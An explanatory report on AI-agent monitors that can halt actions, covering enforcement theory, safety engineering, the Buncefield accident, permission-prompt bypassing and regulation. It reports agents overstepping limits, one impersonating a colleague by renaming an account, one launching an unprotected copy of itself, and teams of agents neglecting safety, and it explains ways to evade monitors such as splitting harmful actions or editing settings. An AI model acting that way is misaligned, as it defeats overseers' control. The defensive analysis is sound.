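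Halting a database migration partway can cause an outage, even if the monitor was right about the next command. Suppose an agent is moving 50,000 customer records from an old table to a new one in batches of 1,000, deleting the originals after it copies each batch. The company's website will switch to the new table only when the migration is finished. If a monitor halts the agent after 30 batches, 30,000 customers can't log in because the website is still reading the old table.

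Databases offer a partial remedy called a transaction, which groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the agent stops early, the database discards the unfinished work. But a long transaction can block other users for hours, and it doesn't cover actions outside the database, such as emails to customers. The agent could instead copy all the records to the new table, switch the website to it, and only then delete the originals. A halt during copying would leave the website running on the old table.

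Engineers who build safety systems for vehicles distinguish a safe state from one in which nothing has gone wrong yet. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 mph, two feet from a wall. It hasn't hit the wall, but it can't stop in time. A car with speed v and maximum deceleration a is safe only if its distance from the wall is at least v²/(2a). At 100 mph, with braking at 8 metres per second squared, that is about 125 metres.

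In the first version of the migration, the agent crosses the corresponding boundary when it deletes the first batch of originals. After that, just stopping the job locks customers out, so the monitor must either act before the deletion or have a way to finish or reverse the job.

Resetting an agent doesn't reverse its effects on other systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for information. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back.

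Wang and colleagues also had a language model analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, but nobody reran the agents to check its judgements. The model judged that restoring the agents' own state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, it judged that the restored agents would have repeated the error because the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule.

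Resuming after a pause can also cause harm. Khan found that both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph could rerun an action that was completed before the pause, which would charge a customer twice if the action were a payment.

### What a monitor that can only stop can enforce

The migration illustrates a general limit, which Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) proves. Schneider considers monitors that watch a program's steps and end the program if the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor can enforce only rules of the form "this bad thing never happens", so it can't enforce a rule that something good eventually happens.

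A halt can remove steps but can't add any. Once a customer has paid for a service, a monitor can block everything the seller's program tries to do except deliver it, but the program may then stop without delivering. Similarly, a monitor can prevent an agent from deleting the old table before the copy is complete, but it can't ensure that the agent completes the copy.

By this standard, extra halts never break a rule, because a stopped program can't do anything bad. Schneider points out that an overly strict rule can still block acceptable behaviour and, in the extreme case, all behaviour. A low number of accidents is therefore weak evidence of a monitor's quality unless the company also measures how much work the agent gets done.

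A halting monitor also has to judge each step without knowing what comes next. Suppose an agent is moving customers to a new table, and a rule requires every customer to be in the old table until the website switches to the new one. If the agent deletes a customer from the old table before the switch, the monitor must stop the migration, even if it would have ended correctly. If the rule instead allows customers to be missing during a migration, the monitor can't guarantee that the migration ever ends.

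A monitor that can do more than halt a program can enforce more rules. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), study monitors that can hold back a program's actions while the program continues as if they had succeeded. The monitor releases the whole sequence once it is valid, much as a database commits a transaction. This can enforce a rule that every run must include an audit, because nothing takes effect until the audit occurs. The method fails when the program needs a real response from outside, such as a reply to an email the monitor is holding back.

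### Harm spread over harmless-looking steps

Even when a rule has the right form, a monitor can enforce it only if it can recognise and prevent the forbidden step. Schneider gives the example of a rule that no user may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a shared resource. Time keeps passing after the program stops, so a monitor can't enforce this rule by halting the program. Schneider also describes a rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. To enforce it, the monitor has to recognise every way of sending a message, including obscure ones.

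Harm is harder to recognize when no single step is harmful. Suppose a company forbids its agent to pay any supplier more than $1,000 a day, and the monitor checks only the size of each payment. An agent that owes $5,000 can send ten payments of $500 in one day, and the monitor will allow them all. A monitor that keeps a running total would stop the third payment. But if two agents pay the same supplier and each has its own monitor, together they can still send $2,000 that day.

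In Schneider's theory, a monitor can remember earlier steps, so splitting a harmful action into several steps doesn't always get it past the monitor. But the developer has to know which combination of steps to look for and give the monitor access to all of them. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) gives the example of private information that flows into a public output.

Rules of this kind cannot distinguish every leak from a harmless report. The monitor observes only one run, but whether an agent's public report reveals a secret may depend on what the report would have contained if the secret had been different. The company can forbid all public reports after the agent has read secret files, but this also blocks reports that reveal nothing.

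### Handing control to something simpler

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and the pilot did not respond to a cockpit warning or the instructor's radio calls. An automatic system then saved the pilot by rolling the wings level and pulling the aircraft out of the dive, which simply disconnecting the controls would not have done. Hobbs and colleagues use this case to introduce run-time assurance, in which a monitor passes on a controller's commands while they are safe and changes or replaces them when they aren't.

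The Simplex architecture is a form of run-time assurance. It pairs a capable controller that engineers can't fully verify with a simple backup that they can (*Synergistic Simplex*, 2026). When the system approaches an unsafe region, a monitor switches to the backup.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. A fast, unverified program sorts a list through an interface that lets it rearrange items but not alter them. A simple check then confirms the order. If the check fails or the program takes too long, a slower, verified program does the sorting. The Boeing 777 applies the same idea, with a sophisticated main controller and a second one based on the older 747's control laws. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the second can handle.

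Sha's conditions for the backup resemble those for a protection layer. The complex component must not be able to corrupt the backup, and the backup must act in time and work despite the faults it is meant to handle. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace verifying the backup in advance. In one case study, neural network controllers provably avoided collisions between groups of F-16s, although these controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands.

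For the database migration, the backup could be a short, tested script that copies the moved records back to the old table. The monitor would have to switch to the script while the script still had everything it needed, for example before the agent could delete the new table. For open-ended work, such as researching a market, nobody can write a simple program that takes over, but such work is often safe to stop.

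The designer must also decide when the agent gets control back. An "unlatched" system returns control as soon as the danger has passed, whereas a "latched" one waits for a separate condition, such as a person's approval. One reason to prefer latching is that an agent that still has the same mistaken plan could cause the same danger again.

### Replacing the risky action

A backup can also be a trained model. *From Refusal to Recovery*, a paper by Pandya, Bland and colleagues at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, describes ReGuard, a small language model trained to supply safer actions as well as detect risky ones. ReGuard learned by trial and error in simulators, where it could find out which actions eventually led to harm.

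In the driving test, ReGuard had to steer a simulated car past obstacles to a goal, using a text description of the car and its surroundings. It reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for the best of five general-purpose models, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, though newer models might do better. A version of the guardrail with direct access to the car's position and surroundings succeeded in 85.2% of runs.

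Pandya and colleagues also let other models drive, with ReGuard intervening only when it predicted danger, and the success rate rose for all three models. A comparison monitor that could only halt had the lowest failure rate, but only because halting ended the simulation before a crash. No more cars reached the goal with it than with no monitor. On a real road, a car at speed would still need a safe manoeuvre.

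A monitor has to detect danger early enough for its particular response to work, so Pandya and colleagues trained ReGuard's detection and recovery together. Adding a separately trained recovery policy to the comparison monitor barely helped. That monitor checked only whether the next action would cause a crash, and by then it was often too late to steer away.

In the e-commerce test, a shopping agent could remove up to five items from a cart to bring it under a $50 budget. One cart held seven items worth $469.89. A Llama model removed cheap items first and went to checkout with $118.98 in the cart, while ReGuard got the total down to $40.94. ReGuard met the budget for seven of the eight carts, the same number as GPT-4o, while the Llama models met it for four or five. With only eight carts, the test shows little more than that the method can work.

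ReGuard also overestimated its ability to recover. It detected only 56% of the driving actions after which its fallback failed to keep the car safe. The method needs a fixed safety rule and a simulator that reliably shows when harm occurs, and few companies have one that can predict what a command will do to their servers.

### When a stop is worth its cost

Any of these interventions may be a mistake. Let C be the cost of a false stop, L the loss that a correct stop prevents, and p the probability that an action is harmful. Letting the action run costs pL on average, and halting it costs (1 − p)C. Halting is therefore cheaper when

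pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + L).

Suppose an action could destroy data worth $10,000. If a false stop costs $1 because the agent tries something else, the monitor should halt the action whenever the probability of harm exceeds about 0.01%. If a false stop ruins an overnight run and costs $500, the threshold rises to 4.8%. If a false stop costs $500 but the action could only destroy a file that would cost $20 to recreate, the threshold is 96%.

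L counts only the loss the stop prevents. If the overnight run's stop comes late and saves $1,000 of the $10,000, the threshold rises from 4.8% to 33%. A stop that causes damage even when correct, as in the half-finished migration, has a smaller net benefit, so it should have a higher threshold.

The right threshold for a halt can be high even when lives are at stake. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors, where people can usually take the stairs after a false alarm, with the F-16's collision system. One pilot thought that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn that system off. A false stop could therefore remove all the protection the system would have given later. Uber had a similar concern about erratic braking. To avoid unnecessary pull-ups, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and recover when they felt they had to. The researchers concluded from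 these tests that pilots would not consider an automatic recovery a nuisance if less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash.

The value of p depends on both the monitor's accuracy and how common dangerous actions are. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. A monitor with the error rates Anthropic measured for auto mode in March would catch 83% of the dangerous actions and wrongly stop 0.4% of the harmless ones.

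| | Stopped | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Harmless | 40 | 9,950 |

Only about 8 of the 48 stops are correct, so a stopped action has a 17% chance of being dangerous. According to the formula, stopping it is worthwhile if the loss from the dangerous action would be more than about five times the loss from a false stop. If only one action in 10,000 were dangerous, 2% of the stops would be correct, and the loss from the dangerous action would have to be about 48 times the loss from a false stop.

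About one in 5,850 of the actions the monitor allows is also dangerous. If a dangerous action would do more than 5,850 times as much harm as a false stop, then under the formula, halting is the better choice even when the monitor finds nothing wrong. An agent can't work if the monitor halts everything, but a company can remove the agent's access to the few most destructive commands.

### Denying one action and letting the agent continue

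Five false stops for every correct one could make an agent useless, and also unsafe if the stops leave tasks half finished. Developers can avoid much of this problem by denying only the flagged action and letting the agent look for another way, as auto mode and Auto-review do. The 40 false stops would cost $40 in total if each required a $1 retry, compared with $20,000 if each ended a $500 run.

Schneider also considered a monitor that, instead of ending a program, notifies it of the violation and lets it take a different step. Adding this option doesn't change which rules monitors can enforce, so the developer gives up no protection in principle.

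Blocking an action can even help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested small, fixed checks on a benchmark that scores the final state of a database. The checks raised task success by blocking changes that would have corrupted the data and made the task impossible to complete.

A halt fails to prevent harm when doing nothing is dangerous, as when a car is heading for an obstacle or a data migration has already deleted some of the originals. If the monitor denies the migration's next batch and the agent finds no alternative, customers stay locked out.

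A strict monitor can also block the repair. After the migration has stopped halfway, restoring the first 1,000 customers still leaves 29,000 locked out. A rule that rejects any action that leaves the system unsafe would reject every step of the repair except the last. *SiLR* (2026) deals with this by trying each proposed action in a simulator and giving one of three verdicts: pass, fail or safe progress. "Safe progress" allows a step that improves matters without fully fixing them. Like ReGuard, this requires a good simulator.

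Another weakness of halts is that the agent may switch to an action that is just as dangerous. An agent that can't run a backup tool might skip the backup and edit the file anyway. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) proposes a system that applies safety requirements to an action's effects, whatever plan the agent is following. Before a file changes, the system checks that an identical copy of the original exists elsewhere, instead of treating a call to a backup tool as proof.

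Finally, a denial may change the agent's next action without correcting the belief behind it. In 31% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, some agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan based on the same mistaken belief. The sample exaggerates the problem because it leaves out runs in which agents corrected themselves and succeeded. Still, an agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy may accept that it can't delete the database and then try to overwrite it. Auto-review's limit on denials would eventually interrupt such an agent only if the reviewer also recognised the later attempts as dangerous.

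## Who can override, disable or test the halt

A monitor with full authority to halt an agent cannot do so if a user has switched it off, a test has left it disconnected or the agent has changed the monitor's settings. In 2005, the Buncefield fuel depot in England had an automatic shutdown with similar authority. Staff tested it periodically, but it was inoperable on the night they needed it.

### The missing padlock at Buncefield

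On the evening of December 10, 2005, petrol from a pipeline began flowing into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. The COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major accident hazards in Britain, gives the official account in *Buncefield*. At 3:05 the next morning, the level gauge stuck while the tank was still filling. The tank's three high-level alarms all relied on that gauge, so none of them sounded. Nobody noticed that the gauge had stuck, because supervisors were used to waiting for an alarm before they acted.

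The tank also had an independent high-level switch, set above the three alarms, that was supposed to close the valves on the incoming pipelines automatically. It did not respond, and the tank overflowed at 5:37 a.m. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped and formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across. Just after 6 a.m. someone pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion and fire injured more than 40 people but killed nobody.

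In normal use, a floating lid inside the tank would rise with the petrol and lift a weight, which triggered the switch. To test the switch, staff raised a lever that had the same effect. They were then supposed to return the lever to the horizontal and padlock it there. The lever also had a lower position, because the same model could be set up to detect low levels, but on Tank 912 this position disabled the switch.

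Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch in July 2004, left the padlock off, apparently because its staff thought the padlock only prevented tampering. After the periodic tests, the lever stayed in the lower position or was free to fall into it.

Every test could therefore succeed and still leave the tank unprotected. Raising the lever showed that the alarm circuit worked, but if the lever then dropped too far, the switch did not work until someone raised the lever again for the next test, which would also succeed. Checking the lever's position after each test would have helped, but testing more often would not have. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal, so safety no longer depends on anyone remembering the padlock.

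According to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, Tank 912 originally had a switch that staff could not test. A testable switch was an improvement, but its test lever also introduced a new way to disable the switch. The site's safety report required a management-of-change exercise whenever staff replaced critical equipment, but nobody considered one for the 2004 switch.

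The gauge had stuck 14 times in the 102 days before the explosion. Supervisors often freed it themselves and did not always log the fault, so the operations manager did not know how unreliable it was. The control room's screen showed a red emergency stop button that nobody had connected, and several supervisors did not know this. Everyone in the control room could also change the alarm settings, although the investigators found no sign that this contributed to the accident.

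### How interruptions lead users to switch checks off

The staff at Buncefield disabled their safeguard by accident. Users of coding agents often do it on purpose.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Only 5% allowed every shell command, but another 43% had approved everything sent to an interpreter such as Python. A Python program can delete files or upload data, so Anthropic considers the interpreter rules equivalent in practice to allowing every command.

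Trębacz and colleagues saw the same behaviour inside OpenAI. A "sizable minority" of staff let Codex run any command beginning with the word "python" outside its sandbox. Users also switch to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox's limits. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off, so a restricted agent could launch an unrestricted one.

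Developers bypass approval prompts because answering them takes time. A developer who gets 100 prompts a day and spends 15 seconds on each would lose 25 minutes a day, and one rule that takes a minute to write would save most of that time. The developer would notice the saving every day and might never encounter the danger. Prompts also prevent overnight work, because the agent stops at the first one until someone answers. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat the friction of approvals as a security risk in its own right.

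Sessions that run with no check can greatly reduce overall protection. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, a risk reduction factor of about 9. If a quarter of all dangerous commands came from sessions with no check, the overall miss rate would be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.11 = 33%, and the factor would fall to 3. The real loss may be smaller, since some people probably turn prompts off only in disposable environments, where an agent can do little damage. Anthropic's figures don't separate those sessions from the rest.

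Most of these users were avoiding manual prompts, and both companies present their automatic reviewers as the remedy. The software company Gusto told Anthropic it adopted auto mode because prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks altogether. People may leave a check on if it interrupts them less, but neither company's figures show how many users still turn the automatic reviewer off.

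### Rules that keep a halt working

A company should decide in advance what happens when the monitor crashes or takes too long to answer. Claude Code and Codex both refuse the action. This stops an attacker from getting a dangerous action through by making the monitor time out, for instance by sending it an enormous command. If outages were always random, refusing would hardly seem worth the lost work. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions and is down 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year. Letting actions go ahead during random outages would raise the miss rate only to about 10.5%. The company can reduce the lost work by refusing only the kinds of action the monitor is meant to stop, while the agent continues to read files and run harmless commands. If a job can't safely stop halfway, the agent also needs a tested fallback that works without the monitor.

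The person whose work a refusal has just interrupted has the strongest reason to override it and is often the only one available. For a short list of destructive actions, a company can require a second person to approve the override. An override should also cover one action and then expire, but some cover more. After a hard denial in Claude Code, a user can run the forbidden command personally, which affects only that command, or switch out of auto mode, which removes the classifier from everything the agent does until the user switches back.

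If a halt is out of service for longer, it needs a substitute or the hazardous work has to stop. Buncefield's operator knew by early April 2004 that the old switch on Tank 912 did not work, but kept using the tank for almost three months before the contractor fitted a new switch. Another busy petrol tank was in use without a working switch for at least nine months.

The watched agent must not be able to change the monitor's settings. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code enforces its permission rules in ordinary software, so instructions in a prompt influence what the model attempts but not what the software allows. The files that hold those rules need protection too. Anthropic says that in most modes Claude Code does not automatically approve changes to a set of protected locations. The mode that skips permission prompts allows these changes without asking, so an agent in that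 mode might be able to weaken a check that later sessions depend on. Keeping the settings where the agent's account cannot write to them prevents this.

Deny rules block the commands they match in every mode, including that one, and an administrator can set them for a whole organisation. A company that expects some of its staff to turn prompts off can protect its production database with a deny rule that matches the command the agent uses. Anthropic also says that a user's own rule for approving commands automatically can't approve a deletion that Claude Code recognises as targeting a critical location.

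Logs should record every stop, override, settings change and period when the monitor was off, along with the name of the person responsible. The agent should not be able to edit the logs, and someone has to read them. At Buncefield, nobody entered the 14 gauge failures in the electronic defect log, and auditors checked whether a safety system existed rather than whether anyone used it.

Finally, staff need to test the whole chain regularly. Engineers call this proof testing, and its purpose is to find faults that stay hidden until an emergency. If such faults occur λ times a year, and staff test every T years and repair what they find, a fault lasts on average for half the interval between tests, so:

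share of time out of action ≈ λT ÷ 2

Suppose a software update disconnects the monitor from the gateway that blocks commands twice a year. With monthly tests, the monitor is disconnected 8.3% of the time. If it misses 10% of dangerous actions when connected, it fails to stop 17.5% of them overall, and the company in the earlier example can expect 0.105 permanent data losses a year instead of 0.06. With daily tests, the monitor is disconnected only 0.3% of the time, and expected losses stay close to 0.06 a year.

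A useful daily test sends an obviously destructive command along the agent's normal route to a decoy database behind the same gateway as the real one. The tester then checks that the decoy still exists, because a log entry reading "blocked" shows only that the monitor decided to block the command. If staff had to change any setting for the test, they also confirm that they have changed it back, which is the step that failed at Buncefield. Blocking one obvious command shows that the halt works from end to end, but it is little evidence of the monitor's accuracy. To measure accuracy, the company needs a large and varied set of dangerous actions, and it should rerun the set whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the agent's tools.

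### The dispute over giving an AI this authority

Supporters of automatic halts can point first to speed, since nobody could have read an alert and intervened in the nine seconds it took to delete PocketOS's database. A classifier also doesn't become less attentive over a long session, as Anthropic's testers did. The power to halt is also much narrower than the power to act, because a monitor that can only refuse commands cannot delete a database or send an email, however badly it errs. Trębacz and colleagues add that the main agent is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle because its job is to finish the task, while the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run.

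Critics answer that a refusal can also do harm, for example by leaving a migration half finished. If the monitor blocks only single actions, most mistakes do little harm, but it still needs a tested backup where inaction is dangerous.

A flawed monitor could also become an obstacle that nobody can remove. It might block a security patch because the patch replaces system files, or block the command that would replace the monitor itself. An attacker could cause similar trouble by planting text that makes everything look dangerous. People therefore need a way to shut the monitor down that does not pass through the monitor or the agent. Because this route can also be used to bypass the halt, it needs the same restrictions and logging as any other override. Bloomfield and Rushby raise a related concern, comparing safety plans that rely on adjusting the AI model itself to a fox guarding a henhouse.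 Fixed rules that the monitor cannot relax partly address this concern.

People may also stop paying attention once they know that a machine is watching. The operator in Uber's test car was watching television. People already pay little attention to routine approvals, so this objection is stronger for rare and serious decisions. A company can respond by sending people only those decisions and occasionally including a harmless test case to check whether they are still paying attention.

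The last objection is that authority held by a machine blurs responsibility. If a monitor lets a deletion through, the agent's developer, the monitor's vendor, the company that set the threshold and the user who gave the instruction can all blame one another. Buncefield shows that the problem is older than AI and that the law can deal with it. The site's legal operator had a board but no employees, and another company managed the daily work. The operator could choose how to carry out its duties but could not delegate its legal obligations. HSE's *Buncefield response* reports almost £10 million in fines and costs and the convictions of five companies, including the contractor that had installed the switch and the firm that had designed it. But the prosecution came after the explosion. To prevent accidents, somebody has to be answerable for the monitor's settings and tests while it is running.

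### Naming a safety lead in a team of agents

Responsibility can also get lost between agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams built from the same model. In the main experiment, they had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to reach 95% would bring the average to $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose how much safety to give up to reduce the cost.

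Each team had a manager and eight programmers, who worked on separate parts of the program. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams built from Claude Mythos Preview than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or to fix problems they found outside their own part.

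The researchers then tried several remedies. The table gives the average improvement in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team and adjusted for differences between models.

| Change | Improvement in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 |
| Written safety specification | 15 |
| Designated safety lead | 26 |
| Safety lead and written specification | 32 |

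The combination was the most reliable, while the safety lead alone had uneven results with two of the five models. The combination also did best on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, although it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6. Diffusion of responsibility explained most of the gap in the sepsis task but much less of the gap in the news task.

The safety lead's power to edit any file in the project was a power to act, so this is not evidence for a power to halt. The closest thing to a halt in the experiment was a reviewer who had to approve each part before its programmer could finish. This did not reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A reviewer who sees one part at a time may have no good reason to refuse it, since each part can be sound even if the finished program sends sepsis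 patients home. Refusal may work better against a single destructive command, which is easier to recognise as the source of the harm. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so the results may not carry over to other models.

A company that runs teams of agents should make one agent or person responsible for the combined result. That agent or person could have the authority to halt actions, but must also run the finished system and look at what it does.

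### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, mainly AI used in listed sensitive areas, such as recruitment, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. Its human-oversight rule (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

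The article gives people the ability to stop the system but does not require the system to stop by itself. A provider could comply without any automatic halt, even if the harm takes nine seconds and nobody could press the button in time. An automatic halt alone would not comply either, because people must be able to intervene. The mention of a safe state is useful because it obliges designers to consider the condition things are in after a stop. One provision does require people to agree before an action goes ahead. When certain systems identify someone remotely by biometrics, two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

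These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Machinery will follow its own rules, which should also apply by August 2028. Providers can keep selling a type of system that was on the market before the relevant date, as long as its design does not change significantly.

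The same regulation narrows the meaning of a safety component. An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, but not if it is meant only for assistance, convenience or efficiency. The definition depends on the provider's stated purpose, so it matters whether a vendor sells a monitor as a safeguard or as a way to save time. Most coding agents will probably fall outside the high-risk rules anyway, which leaves decisions about a halt to developers and customers.

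### What safety standards say about AI

The main guidance on AI in safety equipment is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024), a technical report that informs engineers but sets no requirements. It notes that established functional-safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it, but the report itself does not forbid AI in safety functions. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions.

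The report classifies each use of AI by its role and by how well existing methods can check the technology. Usage levels run from A1, where AI makes automated decisions within a safety system, to D, where it is separate from the safety function and cannot affect it. Technology classes run from I, for AI that engineers can develop and review with existing techniques, to III, for AI that they cannot develop and review this way. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) explains the scheme and applies it to ships that refuel with hydrogen.

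In the hydrogen design, an AI system forecasts how a leak will spread and warns operators early enough to act. A conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves when hydrogen reaches a flammable concentration, whatever the AI predicts. Flehmig and colleagues assign the AI to level D. If the AI fails, operators may take unnecessary action or lose their early warning, but the shutdown still works.

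A replacement for the report, TS 22440, is in preparation. Its first part will set requirements for the same three arrangements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* gives examples, and the comment period on a draft of it closed on April 11, 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as under development.

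Under this scheme, a monitor that only advises staff would probably be at level D. Engineers can use it with existing safety methods as long as they rely on a separate safeguard for protection. If a company gives the same monitor authority to halt and relies on it, the monitor moves towards A1, and a large language model would probably belong in class III, the hardest combination to justify. Updating the monitor also becomes harder. Flehmig and colleagues note that a level D model may continue to learn while in use, but ISO/IEC warns that continuous learning moves a safety function away from the behaviour that engineers tested.
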